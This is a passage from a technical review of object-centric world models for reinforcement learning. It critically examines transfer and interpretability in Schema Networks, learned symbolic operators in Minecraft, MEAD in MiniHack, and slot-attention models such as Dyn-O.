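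The Schema Network was also compared with a Progressive Network, which extends A3C for transfer by freezing the network trained on the first game and connecting a new one to it. Both methods trained for 100,000 frames without the middle wall and then for another 45,000 with it. The Progressive Network needed much of this extra training to learn the new layout. The ball and bricks behaved as before, so the Schema Network already had every schema it needed and learned nothing new.

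These tests change the layout, the number of balls or the arrangement of colours, but not the physics. Gorodetskiy and colleagues similarly added a second ball to their version of the game, and their agent's average score stayed about the same without further training.

### How unequal was the contest?

Kansky and colleagues assume that a separate vision system detects and tracks the entities, and in their experiments they gave the Schema Network the entities directly. The comparison with image-only A3C is therefore unequal, because that agent had to discover the ball from pixels.

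The second version of A3C was meant to correct for this. It received 34 extra image layers, four marking which kind of shape each pixel belonged to and 30 marking the parts of the paddle. That roughly matches the information given to the Schema Network. The extra layers seem to have helped with the offset paddle and juggling, although the scores vary widely, but they made almost no difference in the other two tests. So missing information about entities accounts for only part of the gap.

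Training time is another possible explanation. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) trained A3C on Breakout for 43 million frames, over 200 times as many as Kansky and colleagues used, though the two versions of the game differ, so the frame counts aren't strictly comparable. Kansky and colleagues don't give A3C's score on the standard game after its 200,000 frames, so we can't tell how much of its poor performance was a failure to transfer and how much was a failure to learn Breakout.

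Longer training wouldn't necessarily have helped, though. Gamrian and Goldberg's agent scored 302 on the original game and between 0 and 3 on four versions with small visual changes, such as a rectangle or green lines in the background. Further training on the altered games didn't solve the problem either. The version with the rectangle showed clear negative transfer, as agents trained from scratch reliably passed 300 points, while those that started from the trained network struggled to reach 200 in the same number of frames.

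Gamrian and Goldberg then raised the agent's scores to between 300 and 362 without giving it any objects. They trained a second network to translate each altered image into one that looked like the original game, and fed the translated image to the old policy. This isn't quite zero-shot transfer, because the translator trained on images from the altered game and the researchers used scores in that game to choose the best translator. But the experiment shows that a policy trained on pixels can cope with changes in appearance if something else maps the new images to familiar ones. Changes in appearance posed no such problem for the Schema Network, because whoever supplied the entities would already have decided whether the rectangle was a wall or decoration.

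The comparison remains unequal because Schema Networks plan, while A3C follows a fixed policy. With a wall in the middle of the screen, a planner can look for a new route to the bricks, but A3C repeats whatever worked before. A scene-level world model with a planner might have closed much of the gap, but the experiment didn't include one. The results therefore support the combination of entities, local rules and planning, but don't show how much the entities contribute.

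The entities were also smaller than objects. Each pixel of an object was a separate entity with one of 53 possible labels: 21 for parts of a brick, 30 for parts of the paddle, one for walls and one for the ball. The model had no information that the 30 paddle parts formed one object. Gorodetskiy and colleagues, who also supplied the type of object at every pixel, point out that applying their schemas is equivalent to sliding small filters over the image. They describe the model as a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to their neighbours. This suggests that much of the transfer came from using the same local rules everywhere on a labelled grid, and less from dividing the scene into whole objects.

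Later tests on more games also give reason to doubt that object inputs are enough. *HackAtari* (2024) provides 50 variations on 16 Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games, many simpler than the originals, and found that performance dropped on most variations for both object-centric and pixel-based agents. The object-centric agents learned policies and didn't plan with a learned world model, so the result doesn't contradict Kansky and colleagues, but it makes it less likely that the entities alone produced their result.

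### Sorting objects by what happens to them

Schema Networks received a label for every piece of the scene, but James and colleagues gave their agent objects without saying what they were or whether any two were alike. They did supply the agent's skills, as options. An option is an action that may take many small steps, such as walking to an item. It consists of the states where it can start, a policy for carrying it out, and a rule for when it ends.

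The agent tries options at random and records the state before and after each one. It groups the results by outcome, so opening a door and closing one are separate cases even if the same option does both. For each case, it learns a precondition by training a classifier to recognise when the option will work, and an effect by estimating the resulting state of the objects that change. The precondition and effect together form an operator. The agent writes its operators in a standard planning language, so an existing planner can search for a sequence that reaches the goal.

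At this stage every object has its own operators, and what the agent knows about one door is no use at the next. To generalise, the agent compares effect profiles. If option $o$ has $n$ separate cases, the profile of object $i$ is

$$\text{EffectProfile}(i, o) = \{E_i^{o(1)}, \ldots, E_i^{o(n)}\},$$

where $E_i^{o(k)}$ is what case $k$ does to the object, which may be nothing. Two objects belong to the same type if their profiles match for every option. Suppose there are two doors and a block, and the only option is to open a door. One case opens the first door and the other opens the second. Both doors therefore have a profile of "opens" and "nothing", in some order, while the block has "nothing" twice. The agent merges the doors into one type and replaces their separate operators with one that applies to any door.

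In a simple world with three blocks and a hand, grouping objects into types reduced 30 operators to six. The agent put the three blocks in one type and the hand in another, as a person would.

In a larger crafting game with 23 objects, including wood, iron, grass and rock, the learned types were less neat. After 20 episodes of random play, the agent had grouped two of the four pieces of iron with the wood and gold, which it had used to make things. It grouped the other two with the grass and rock, because it had picked them up but never crafted anything with them. All four pieces of iron are interchangeable in the game, so an agent that learns its own types can separate equivalent objects because it happened to use them differently.

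Grouping objects by effect can also merge ones that differ in an important way. The game's three workshops became one type because none of the agent's actions changed them, even though each is used to make a different item. The agent therefore has to track each workshop's identity as well as its type.

### From one Minecraft level to the next

James and colleagues tested transfer in Minecraft. Each level had five rooms joined by doors, some of which opened only with a lever. The agent had to fetch a pickaxe, break a gold block and a redstone block, use the pieces to craft gold ingots and then a clock, and open a chest. The shortest plan for one level took 28 options and hundreds of small movements.

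The agent received a separate image of each object, its own view and a list of what it was carrying. It also had nine skills, including walking to an item, picking it up and toggling a door. So it learned from pixels, but didn't have to pick out the objects in a scene or learn how to walk through a door.

The five levels differed in where the objects and doors were. The agent kept the operators from earlier levels, but it couldn't use them at once. Standing in front of one closed door looks the same as standing in front of another, so the images alone don't show which door will open. In each new level, the agent had to add labels based on its coordinates and link them to particular objects. The operator for opening a door shows the division:

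| Part of the operator | In a new level |
|---|---|
| The agent is facing a closed door | Transfers |
| The door is closed | Transfers |
| The agent is at a particular location | The agent must relearn it |
| The door is the one at that location | The agent must relearn it |
| Afterwards the door is open and the agent is facing an open door | Transfers |

James and colleagues measured this few-shot transfer by counting how many times the agent had to use an option before its model predicted that the best plan would work. The number falls with each level the agent has seen, and approaches the number needed to learn the location labels alone. They plot the results on a scale from 200 to 950 uses, but give no exact figure for the reduction. Transfer can't remove the need to learn the location labels, because an agent exploring at random still has to visit every important place in the new level.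 The agent also has to learn fewer new operators as it sees more levels.

James and colleagues averaged the results over 80 runs with the levels in random order. This controls for differences in difficulty between levels, so the saving on later levels must come from learning on earlier ones.

However, the test covers only a narrow kind of change. The object types and skills stayed the same, and the system that compressed the images had been fitted to pictures from the different levels. An unfamiliar kind of door would have been a harder test. The graph also measures how soon the model was good enough to contain the best plan, not how much reward the agent collected.

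It's also unclear how much the objects contributed here. In *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (2022), James, Rosman and Konidaris describe a similar method that learns symbols from the agent's own point of view, without separate objects. They tested it on ten levels of a maze game with ladders, doors and keys, and the experience needed for a new level also fell. They expect the version without objects to scale poorly as the number of objects grows, which is plausible, but the Minecraft test didn't compare the two methods.

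### Reading the rules

Kansky and colleagues call the structures in a Schema Network "amenable to human interpretation", since different causes have separate schemas and a wrong prediction is easier to trace to its source. The paddle example supports this, because a person can check each of its conditions against the game. But the paper doesn't show any learned schemas, so readers can't judge how clear they are. Gorodetskiy and colleagues' model has separate rule matrices for different attributes and for rewards, and each matrix can hold up to 500 schemas, which is probably too many for anyone to follow as a whole.

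A readable schema can also be wrong about the game. Gorodetskiy and colleagues report that some of their schemas depended on an action that had no influence on the event and had only occurred alongside it during training. For example, such a schema might require the player to press left for the ball to bounce off a wall. To deal with this, the researchers made the planner prefer schemas without actions, but they left the false rules in the model.

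James and colleagues print many of their operators, which makes their claim easier to assess. The learned structure is readable, but the agent gives its symbols names like symbol_37, so the operator for opening a door is a list of numbered terms until someone works out what they stand for. For Minecraft, the researchers show each symbol as a picture, such as a view of a closed door. For the blocks, they manually replaced the numbers with names like HandEmpty, which makes the operators easier to read.

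The paper's list of errors is the best evidence that reading the operators is useful. In one operator, the only condition for breaking the gold block is that the agent is standing in front of it. The agent also needs the pickaxe, but in the training data it was always carrying the pickaxe by the time it reached the gold. Anyone who knows the game can spot the missing condition and predict that the agent will plan to break the block with its bare hands in a level where it finds the gold first. Another operator has an unnecessary condition, that the agent must have the pickaxe to walk to a door. The agent also put one of four similar doors in a type of its own, and gave a 79 per cent chance of success to a crafting step that always works.

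Both agents plan with their learned rules, so someone reading the rules might be able to predict what the agents will do, but neither Kansky and colleagues nor James and colleagues tested this. The people who found the mistakes in the Minecraft operators had designed the method and knew the game, and no one has tested whether an outsider could find or correct the same mistakes.

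## Items and attributes in MiniHack: the MEAD experiments

Since A3C doesn't plan, comparing it with Schema Networks couldn't separate the benefit of objects from the benefit of planning. GX-Chen and colleagues ran a closer comparison, giving DreamerV3 and PPO the same items and attributes that their own agent, MEAD (Model-based Exploration of abstracted Attribute Dynamics), uses as the states of its learned world model. They also tested the agents on types of item absent from training, which the Taxi, Sokoban and Minecraft experiments did not do. MEAD often used the new items correctly at once. DreamerV3 and PPO, after pretraining with the same kind of exploration reward, learned more slowly than when trained from scratch.

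### Asking for a change

Most of the experiments use MiniHack, a set of small levels built on the dungeon game NetHack. On each frame the agent receives a grid of 21 × 79 symbols, of 5,976 possible types, along with a text message, its inventory and some numbers about its condition. An object mapping turns all of this into an abstract state

$$X = \{(\alpha^{(1)}, \xi^{(1)}), \ldots, (\alpha^{(N)}, \xi^{(N)})\},$$

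where $\alpha$ is the identity of an item and $\xi$ is its attribute. A room might be {(wand, in world), (stairs, in world), (agent, in world)}. MiniHack items can have six attributes: in world, standing on (meaning that the agent is on top of the item), in inventory, levitating, used and removed. The state doesn't record where anything is.

The agent acts by choosing a behaviour $b = (\alpha, \xi')$, which requests that item $\alpha$ be given attribute $\xi'$. If it chooses (wand, in inventory), a separate low-level skill presses the keys to pick up the wand. With $N$ items and $m$ attributes there are $N \times m$ behaviours, so the three-item room has 18. Most are impossible, such as putting the stairs in the inventory, and the agent has to find out which ones work. A behaviour ends when the abstract state changes or after a fixed number of moves (eight for DreamerV3 and PPO). GX-Chen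 and colleagues call a behaviour competent if its skill usually makes the requested change within that limit.

This setup is called an abstracted item-attribute MDP, or Ab-MDP. A neural network has to learn from experience which other items affect a change, whereas the relations for Taxi were written by hand.

The main tests take place in five rooms. In three of them, the agent must find a horn or a wand and cast a freezing spell with it. In the other two, it must find boots or a potion and use them to levitate. Each room takes at least three behaviours to solve: standing on the item, picking it up and using it. What makes this harder is that the items appear in random places and in many varieties, including 27 kinds of wand in one room.

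### Predicting success instead of the next state

World models usually predict the whole next state, which GX-Chen and colleagues call generative modelling. With five items and six attributes, there are $6^5 = 7{,}776$ states to choose from. MEAD's model is discriminative, meaning that it only estimates the probability that a behaviour will succeed:

$$q(X_t, b_t) = \Pr\big((\alpha, \xi') \in X_{t+1} \mid X_t, b_t\big).$$

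If the behaviour succeeds, the model assumes that the requested attribute changes and everything else stays as it was. If the behaviour fails, the model assumes that nothing changes. Writing $X'$ for the state with the one requested change, and $q$ for the success probability, the prediction is

$$\Pr(X_{t+1} = X') = q, \qquad \Pr(X_{t+1} = X_t) = 1 - q.$$

Each behaviour therefore has two possible outcomes, however many items the room contains.

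The training data come from counting. If the agent has tried to pick up the wand 20 times from the same state and succeeded 18 times, the target $\rho$ is about 0.9. A network $f_\theta$ then learns to match these targets by minimising the average of

$$-\rho \log f_\theta(X, b) - (1 - \rho)\log\big(1 - f_\theta(X, b)\big).$$

The network uses attention, which weights each item according to the requested behaviour. In principle, it can learn that the wand matters for casting a spell and the stairs do not.

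GX-Chen and colleagues also had the agent plan directly with the table of counts instead of a network, and found that it needed more experience. The table has to start again with each new kind of wand, while a network can apply what it has learned about one wand to the next. The result supports the expectation that sharing knowledge between items speeds up learning, at least within a room.

One MEAD experiment compared the discriminative and generative approaches by fitting one model of each type to the same recordings of a hand-written expert playing the horn room. The recordings held between 100 and 10,000 transitions, and the two networks differed only in their output. The discriminative model produced better plans when data were scarce. The test included no new rooms or items, so it is evidence about sample efficiency, not transfer.

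The drawback is that one behaviour often changes two things. MEAD also played a 2D crafting game, where making wooden stairs uses up a plank, but MEAD's model predicts that the plank will still be there. The agent can usually recover from this error because it checks the real state after each behaviour and plans again.

GX-Chen and colleagues describe a case where replanning comes too late. An agent with one plank must make wooden stairs and a wooden door, each of which needs a plank, and it can't collect more once it starts crafting. It should therefore collect a second plank first. MEAD would instead plan to make both from the one plank, and would replan only after making the stairs, when it has no wood left for the door. This hypothetical case doesn't occur in the games they tested, but consumable supplies are common enough that it matters for wider use.

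They suggest fixing the problem with behaviours that change two items at once. With three items and three attributes, this raises the number of behaviours from 9 to 27. With ten items and six attributes, it would rise from 60 to 1,620, so the fix loses some of the simplicity that made the model easy to learn.

### Exploring and then planning

MEAD trains without any reward from the game. Instead, it gives itself a bonus for trying things it has seldom tried:

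$$r_{\text{intr}}(X, b) = \sqrt{\frac{T}{N(X, b) + \epsilon T}}.$$

$N(X, b)$ is the number of times the agent has tried behaviour $b$ in state $X$, $T$ is the total number of abstract steps so far, and $\epsilon$ is 0.001. After 1,000 steps, an untried behaviour has a bonus of about 31.6, one tried ten times has 9.5, and one tried a hundred times has 3.1.

The most interesting behaviour may be several steps away. An agent that has never used a potion must first walk to one and pick it up. MEAD finds such sequences with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined states by adding one behaviour at a time. Apart from a few random choices, the search uses only behaviours that the model predicts are more than 50% likely to succeed. It looks up to four steps ahead for the largest bonus. The agent carries out the first behaviour on the best path and then searches again. In the room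 with 27 kinds of wand, the agent discovered many more possible changes with this search than by acting at random.

To use what MEAD has learned, the researchers give it a function that returns 1 for goal states and 0 for all others. It then plans with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network of weighted links. The length of each link is

$$d = -\log f_\theta(X, b).$$

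Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the shortest path is the sequence of behaviours most likely to succeed. A path of three fairly safe steps can therefore be shorter than a path of one risky step.

| Route | Success probability of each step | Total length | Chance that the whole route works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.061 | 0.94 |
| One step | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.60 |

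Dijkstra's algorithm picks the three-step route, although a planner that counted steps would pick the other.

This calculation gives the chance that every step works the first time. But MEAD's model also assumes that a failed behaviour leaves the state unchanged, so the agent could try again. At least one of three attempts at the risky step would succeed with probability $1 - 0.4^3 = 0.936$, almost the same as for the long route. On average, the direct step would take 1.7 attempts, while the three safe steps would take 3.1 in total. MEAD's planner therefore chooses the more reliable route over the faster one, which makes sense if a failure might waste a potion but wastes time if failures do no harm.

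### Learning from scratch

GX-Chen and colleagues first trained each agent separately on each game. Besides the five MiniHack rooms, they used three crafting tasks of two to four steps. The longest required the agent to fetch an axe, chop down a tree, make a plank and make stairs or a door. In MiniHack they also tested MuZero, which learns a generative world model and plans with tree search.

PPO needed around ten million frames, compared with hundreds of thousands for DreamerV3. MuZero was less efficient than DreamerV3. MEAD matched PPO's best scores, and the researchers estimate that it needed roughly a tenth of DreamerV3's experience.

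The abstraction helped all the agents. Without it, three established methods still did poorly in MiniHack after 50 million frames. A fourth, E3B, did better but needed more frames than PPO did with the abstraction. However, the abstraction includes ready-made skills as well as a list of items. An agent in the raw game has to learn how to walk to a wand and which keys to press, so its poor score doesn't show how much the list of items helps by itself.

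MEAD's frame counts also exclude the work of creating its skills. In the main MiniHack experiments, a programmer wrote the skills. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning instead, MEAD performed about as well, but training the skills used up to 20 million frames, hundreds of times as many as MEAD needed to learn a room.

MEAD's planner also receives the goal function, whereas DreamerV3 and PPO have to discover which states earn a reward. This advantage may account for part of MEAD's lead, but the experiment didn't measure how much.

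### New rooms and new items

In the transfer tests, MEAD first explored for 200,000 frames without a task reward, then trained in a target room for up to 50,000 more frames. The tests used two kinds of pretraining.

The first took place in a sandbox that could contain every relevant type of item: levitation boots, rings and potions, and freezing horns and wands. Each type had a 50 per cent chance of appearing. The target rooms therefore contained familiar items, but usually fewer of them. MEAD scored well there before any further training and soon reached its best score.

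The second experiment started in a room with only freezing horns and wands. Two of the target rooms had the same items in different proportions, and the other two had levitation boots or potions, which MEAD had never encountered. MEAD did reasonably well with them straight away and improved with practice.

This is zero-shot transfer to new item types, which requires items of different types to behave alike. The items in these rooms behave alike partly because of how the researchers described them. In the raw game, drinking a potion and zapping a wand use different keys and have different effects. In the abstract state, the agent solves both rooms by making the same three requests: stand on the item, put it in the inventory, and make it "used". The hand-written object mapping gives the attribute "used" to a freezing item when its spell ends the game and to a levitation item when levitating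 ends the game. The low-level skill can already perform the drinking action.

MEAD therefore had to generalise that an item in the inventory can become used. It learned this from wands and horns and applied it to potions and boots, and the game rewarded it for doing so. The rooms had no poison potion, so an agent that used everything it picked up did not risk drinking one.

### The same objects without the transfer

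The DreamerV3 and PPO results are the most informative part of the paper. Both agents received the same abstract state and behaviours as MEAD, so the comparison tests whether the object-centric state is enough to produce transfer.

GX-Chen and colleagues pretrained DreamerV3 with two different exploration rewards: the count-based bonus that MEAD used, and a bonus that was larger where several predictors disagreed. After either kind of pretraining, DreamerV3 earned almost nothing in its 50,000 frames in the sandbox tests. With up to 300,000 frames, its scores began to rise, but more slowly than those of a DreamerV3 agent trained from scratch. PPO also learned more slowly after pretraining, so both agents showed negative transfer.

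The researchers then changed DreamerV3's pretraining by rewarding it for using items, which is what it would have to do in the target rooms.

| Agent | Reward during pretraining | Result in the new rooms |
|---|---|---|
| MEAD | Exploration only | Good scores at once, then rapid improvement |
| DreamerV3 | Exploration only | Slower than starting from scratch |
| PPO | Exploration only | Slower than starting from scratch |
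| DreamerV3 | Using items | Faster than starting from scratch, but not as good as MEAD |

With the task-matched reward, DreamerV3 generally learned faster than it did from scratch, even in rooms with unfamiliar items. The two cases used the same state and differed only in the reward, so an object-centric state doesn't guarantee transfer or fully explain it when it happens.

GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the sandbox caused a distribution shift, because it usually held more items than the target rooms. That may be part of the reason, but MEAD performed well despite the same shift.

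The two agents differ in several other ways. DreamerV3 receives a set of items but compresses it into a single vector, which its world model uses to make predictions. It is therefore a scene-level world model with object-centric inputs, so its failure is compatible with the idea that objects help when the model keeps them separate.

But DreamerV3 also started each new room with an untrained policy and reward function, because the researchers transferred only its world model. It therefore couldn't perform well immediately, whatever its world model contained. The researchers also tried keeping the policy and reward function learned during exploration, but this worked no better. MEAD doesn't have this problem because it has no policy to retrain. It receives the goal function and plans a route with the model it already has.

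A fairer test would give both agents the same planner and goal function. MuZero plans with tree search, but the researchers left it out of the transfer tests, and they compared the generative version of MEAD's model only on recordings from one room. So we can't tell how much of the transfer came from modelling items separately, predicting only success or failure, or planning towards a known goal.

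Other evidence suggests that exploration without a task reward can prepare an agent for new tasks. In *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius used a world model that represents objects separately. A simulated robot that had only explored then handled objects without further training. This makes it unlikely that DreamerV3 failed simply because its pretraining had no task.

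The numbers of independent training runs were small throughout.

| Experiment | MEAD | DreamerV3 | PPO | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, from scratch | 4 | 3 | 3 | not tested |
| MiniHack, from scratch | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Each transfer test | 3 | 3 for each type of pretraining | at least 3 | not tested |
| Longer task | 3 from scratch, 3 pretrained | 3 from scratch, 3 pretrained | at least 3 | not tested |

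Three runs are enough to notice that DreamerV3 scores almost nothing while MEAD succeeds, especially as the pattern was similar across the rooms, but too few to tell whether smaller differences are real.

### A task twice as long

Solving the last environment takes at least six behaviours instead of three. The agent has to collect a levitation item and a freezing item, levitate, and then cast the freezing spell. The order matters because a levitating agent can't pick anything up.

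MEAD had explored for 200,000 frames with freezing items before entering this room, but it no longer performed well without further training. With more training, the pretrained agent succeeded most of the time. MEAD trained from scratch scored higher, although its training was less stable. DreamerV3 never found the solution, with or without pretraining, and PPO still scored zero after 20 million frames.

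Pretraining probably taught MEAD that picking up a wand and casting the spell is enough to finish the task. That was true in the freezing rooms, but in the longer room the agent has to levitate first, which it had never done during pretraining. A plan from the pretrained model would therefore leave out levitation. Pretraining lowered MEAD's eventual score, so this may be a case of negative transfer, although the difference could be due to chance with only three runs on each side.

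Transfer worked when a new item fitted the pattern MEAD had already learned, and failed when the task added a new condition. MEAD was still the only agent to learn the longer task, but it did so through exploration and planning rather than earlier experience.

### Did the names of the items help?

The agents received each item's identity as a vector, computed by averaging the GloVe vectors of the words in the game's description of the item. GloVe learns word vectors from large collections of text, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. "Wooden wand" and "metal wand" therefore have similar vectors before the agent has interacted with either. The vectors stayed frozen during training.

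GloVe's word vectors could have helped MEAD with unfamiliar items. If the vectors for "potion" and "wand" are similar, a network trained on wands may produce sensible outputs for potions because of what GloVe learned from text.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MEAD without the word vectors, but only when training from scratch. They gave each item a random vector, which the network could adjust as it learned. The word vectors helped a little in the rooms with many kinds of wand or potion, but MEAD still performed well without them. They take this as a hint that the abstraction is useful mainly because it separates identity from attribute.

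That may be right for training from scratch, where the agent can learn what each item does by trying it. But if an unseen potion had a random vector, the network would have no experience with it and no information from its name. The researchers kept the word vectors in all the transfer tests, so their experiment doesn't answer the question for unseen items, where it matters most.

DreamerV3 and PPO received the same word vectors and still transferred badly after exploration, so the vectors can't be sufficient for good transfer. They may not be necessary either. In another comparison, GX-Chen and colleagues replaced the network with a method that clusters attributes without using identities. Combined with Dijkstra planning, this method worked in MiniHack, though less well than MEAD, and failed completely in the crafting game. This suggests that an agent can do fairly well in MiniHack using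 attributes alone.

If MEAD does the same, its transfer to potions needs no knowledge of potions. The network could have learned that anything in the inventory is worth trying to use. Researchers could test this by giving all unseen items random vectors and adding some useless items to the room. An agent that relies only on attributes would try to use the useless items too.

### Where the items come from

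MEAD needs someone to provide the object mapping. For MiniHack, the mapping is a hand-written program that removes walls and floors, finds items on the map and in the inventory, and reads the game's messages. For instance, if the message begins "you see here", the program marks an item as "standing on".

They also trained a neural network to do the hand-written program's job. A random policy played the horn room for 100,000 transitions, the program labelled every one, and the network learned to reproduce the labels. The network made some mistakes, but MEAD planned about as well with it as with the program.

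This shows that MEAD can tolerate an imperfect mapping, but it still needs a programmer to write the program that produces the labels. The test also used the room with the least variety, since there is only one kind of horn. The network learned to categorise items from labelled examples, so there is little reason to expect it to recognise a potion that wasn't among them. The zero-shot results with new items all used the hand-written mapping, which already covered potions. GX-Chen and colleagues consider the mapping the main limitation of their work, and how an agent could discover items and attributes for itself an open question.

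Attributes must also be discrete. They can record that an item is in the inventory or on the floor, but not that it is 2.3 metres away and moving left. The low-level skills can use exact positions and speeds, so the agent can still act in environments where these matter, but the world model can't represent them. This makes little difference for a wand on the floor, but in Breakout it would leave out nearly everything about the ball that is needed for planning.

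The skills are a further source of error. They succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on average, but only 10 per cent in some states. One skill chose an item from the inventory at random, so it could drink the wrong potion. Another walked in a straight line and might step on a different item on the way. MEAD learns from the results of its behaviours, so its probabilities reflect both whether the game allows a change and how reliably the skill makes it. A low probability may mean that the change is impossible or only that a programmer wrote the skill badly, and the model cannot distinguish between the two.

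### Reading MEAD's graphs

GX-Chen and colleagues describe MEAD's world model as interpretable, and their main evidence is a pair of graphs. Each box in a graph is an abstract state, and each arrow is a change that the model considers likely, along with its probability. The smaller graph shows a room with a wand:

| Change to the wand | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| In world → standing on | 0.990 |
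| Standing on → in inventory | 0.997 |
| In inventory → used | 0.988 |

This is easy to follow, and because MEAD plans with these probabilities, a reader who knows the goal can also work out what the agent will do and the plan's chance of success under the model, which is 97.5 per cent. A reader couldn't work these out from the weights of PPO's policy.

However, the graph shows only a selection of the model's predictions. In Glanois and colleagues' terms, it is closer to an explanation of a black box than to an interpretable model, because the rules remain in a neural network. The graph covers only one starting state. It shows what the network predicts for this wand in this room, but not which conditions those predictions depend on, as the rules from *Pitfall!* or Minecraft would. The researchers also left out unlikely changes and irrelevant items. The graph has five arrows in total, while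 each state has 40 to 50 possible behaviours.

The larger graph, from the task with levitation and freezing, shows both the value and the dangers of such drawings. The model gives the wand a 0.92 chance of working when the agent is levitating and only about 0.3 when it isn't, so a reader can see that the agent has learned to levitate first. Multiplying the six probabilities along the solution gives 0.66, so by the model's estimate the agent will have to repeat a step or change its plan about one time in three.

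Four of the arrows are wrong. They lead out of states in which the wand is already used, for example to a state where the agent then walks to the stairs. The object mapping only marks a wand as used when the game has ended, so no state can follow. The network had no training data for these transitions but predicted them anyway. The errors are probably harmless, but a reader who trusts the labels would miss them without knowing how the mapping defines "used".

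Missing arrows are harder to interpret. The graph has an arrow for picking up the boots while the wand is on the floor, but none for picking them up when the agent already has the wand, although the agent should be able to pick them up in either case. Every state has at most one arrow leading into it, which suggests that the drawing program kept only the first route it found to each state. The graph also has no arrow for picking up the wand while levitating. The game doesn't allow that move, but a reader can't tell whether the model has learned the rule or the program left out the arrow.

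The second kind of evidence is a set of plots of the network's internal vectors. Each item-attribute pair has a vector of 128 numbers, which the researchers reduced to two for plotting. After training with freezing items, the vectors fell mostly into groups by attribute. Unfamiliar levitation items largely joined the same groups, so a potion in the inventory was near a wand in the inventory. GX-Chen and colleagues offer this grouping as an explanation for the transfer to new items.

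But the vectors were already grouped mainly by attribute before training, because the researchers had given each attribute its own input code. During training, items separated by identity within each group, and the stairs, which the agent uses differently, moved away from the attribute groups. The position of the levitation items is consistent with the researchers' explanation, but it may largely reflect the input encoding. A more direct test would be to move a potion's vector out of the inventory group and see whether the agent stops trying to drink the potion.

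## Object slots learned from video: Dyn-O in Procgen games

MEAD could plan with items it had never handled, but only because a programmer had written an object mapping that already recognised them. A network can also learn to divide an image into objects without labels, by redrawing the image from a small number of slots. *Dyn-O* (2025), by Zizhao Wang and colleagues, built a world model on such slots and tested it on unseen levels of video games. Its predictions looked better than DreamerV3's in most games. However, it had outside help in finding the objects, and the test didn't measure how well an agent would play.

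### Dividing an image among slots

Many slot-based models use slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. An image network first turns the picture into feature vectors $x_1, \ldots, x_N$, each describing one patch. Slot attention then distributes the patches among $K$ slots, which start as random vectors drawn from a single learned distribution.

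Each round begins by scoring how well patch $i$ matches slot $j$:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{k(x_i) \cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the slot's present vector, and $k$ and $q$ are learned linear maps into a common space of $D$ dimensions. The network turns the scores into shares:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{M_{il}}}$$

The sum runs over the slots, so the shares of each patch add up to one. If one slot takes 0.9 of a patch, the others share the remaining 0.1, and in this sense the slots compete. Without competition, every slot could represent the same prominent object and omit the rest of the image.

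Each slot then takes a weighted mean of the patches it has won:

$$u_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\, v(x_i), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{l} a_{lj}}$$

where $v$ is a third learned map. A small recurrent network, the same one for every slot, combines $u_j$ with the old slot vector to produce the new one. Locatello and colleagues ran three rounds of this.

Suppose an image has three patches, two showing a potion and one showing a key, and there are two slots.

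| Patch | Share to slot A | Share to slot B | Weight in A's mean | Weight in B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of potion | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Bottom of potion | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Key | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.75 |

Slot A is now mostly potion and slot B mostly key. In the next round, A should match the potion patches better and the key patch worse, so the division gets sharper.

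The training signal comes from a decoder, which turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask marking where that picture applies, then combines the results into one image. Training reduces the difference between this image and the original. Slots tend to represent whole objects, probably because redrawing a whole potion from one vector is easier than redrawing half a potion and half a key.

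On simple rendered scenes with up to six objects, the masks scored 98.8 out of 100 for agreement with the true outlines. The masks remained good when Locatello and colleagues tested the network on scenes with up to ten objects and raised the number of slots from 7 to 11. But the researchers expected the method to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures.

### Why a slot has no name

The slots all start as samples from the same distribution and pass through the same network, so they are interchangeable. Locatello and colleagues prove that reordering the starting vectors only reorders the final slots. Slot 3 could therefore hold the key on one run and the potion on the next, even with the same image.

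By design, any slot can hold any object, so nothing the network learns about potions is tied to slot 3. But a reader can't tell from the label "slot 3" what the slot holds, as they could from "scroll: on floor". A person can display a slot's mask to see which part of the image it covers. Locatello and colleagues recommend this check, but say more work is needed to show how far the masks explain a network's predictions.

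Video adds another difficulty, because a network that starts afresh on every frame may put the key in slot 3 in one frame and the potion there in the next. A world model that follows slot 3 would then have to predict a key that jumps across the room and becomes a potion. Locatello and colleagues worked only with still images. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes two extensions to video, SAVi and SAVi++, which make slots more consistent over time by also predicting the image's motion or depth.

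### Borrowed masks

Dyn-O first learns to find objects, then learns to predict their behaviour. The Cosmos tokenizer, a pretrained network, turns each frame into a 14 × 14 grid of feature vectors. Slot attention then divides these 196 vectors among a fixed number of slots (31, 47 or 63, depending on the game).

Without further guidance, the method often split one fish among several slots in BigFish, a game where the player is a fish that eats smaller fish. Wang and colleagues therefore used SAM2, a pretrained segmentation model that outlines the objects in an image. During training, SAM2's masks restrict each slot to the patches of one outlined object.

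Running SAM2 at every step of a game would be too expensive, so the training gradually withdraws the masks. After $u$ of $U$ updates, the probability of training without a mask is

$$p = \frac{\log(1 + u)}{\log(1 + U)}.$$

The logarithm phases the masks out quickly. The published settings imply about 234,000 updates. After the first 1 per cent of them, the network works without masks 63 per cent of the time, and by the halfway point it does so 94 per cent of the time.

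The researchers scored how well the slots separated the objects in four games, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Game | No masks | Dyn-O, masks withdrawn | Masks always available |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Dodgeball | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| CoinRun | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| StarPilot | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

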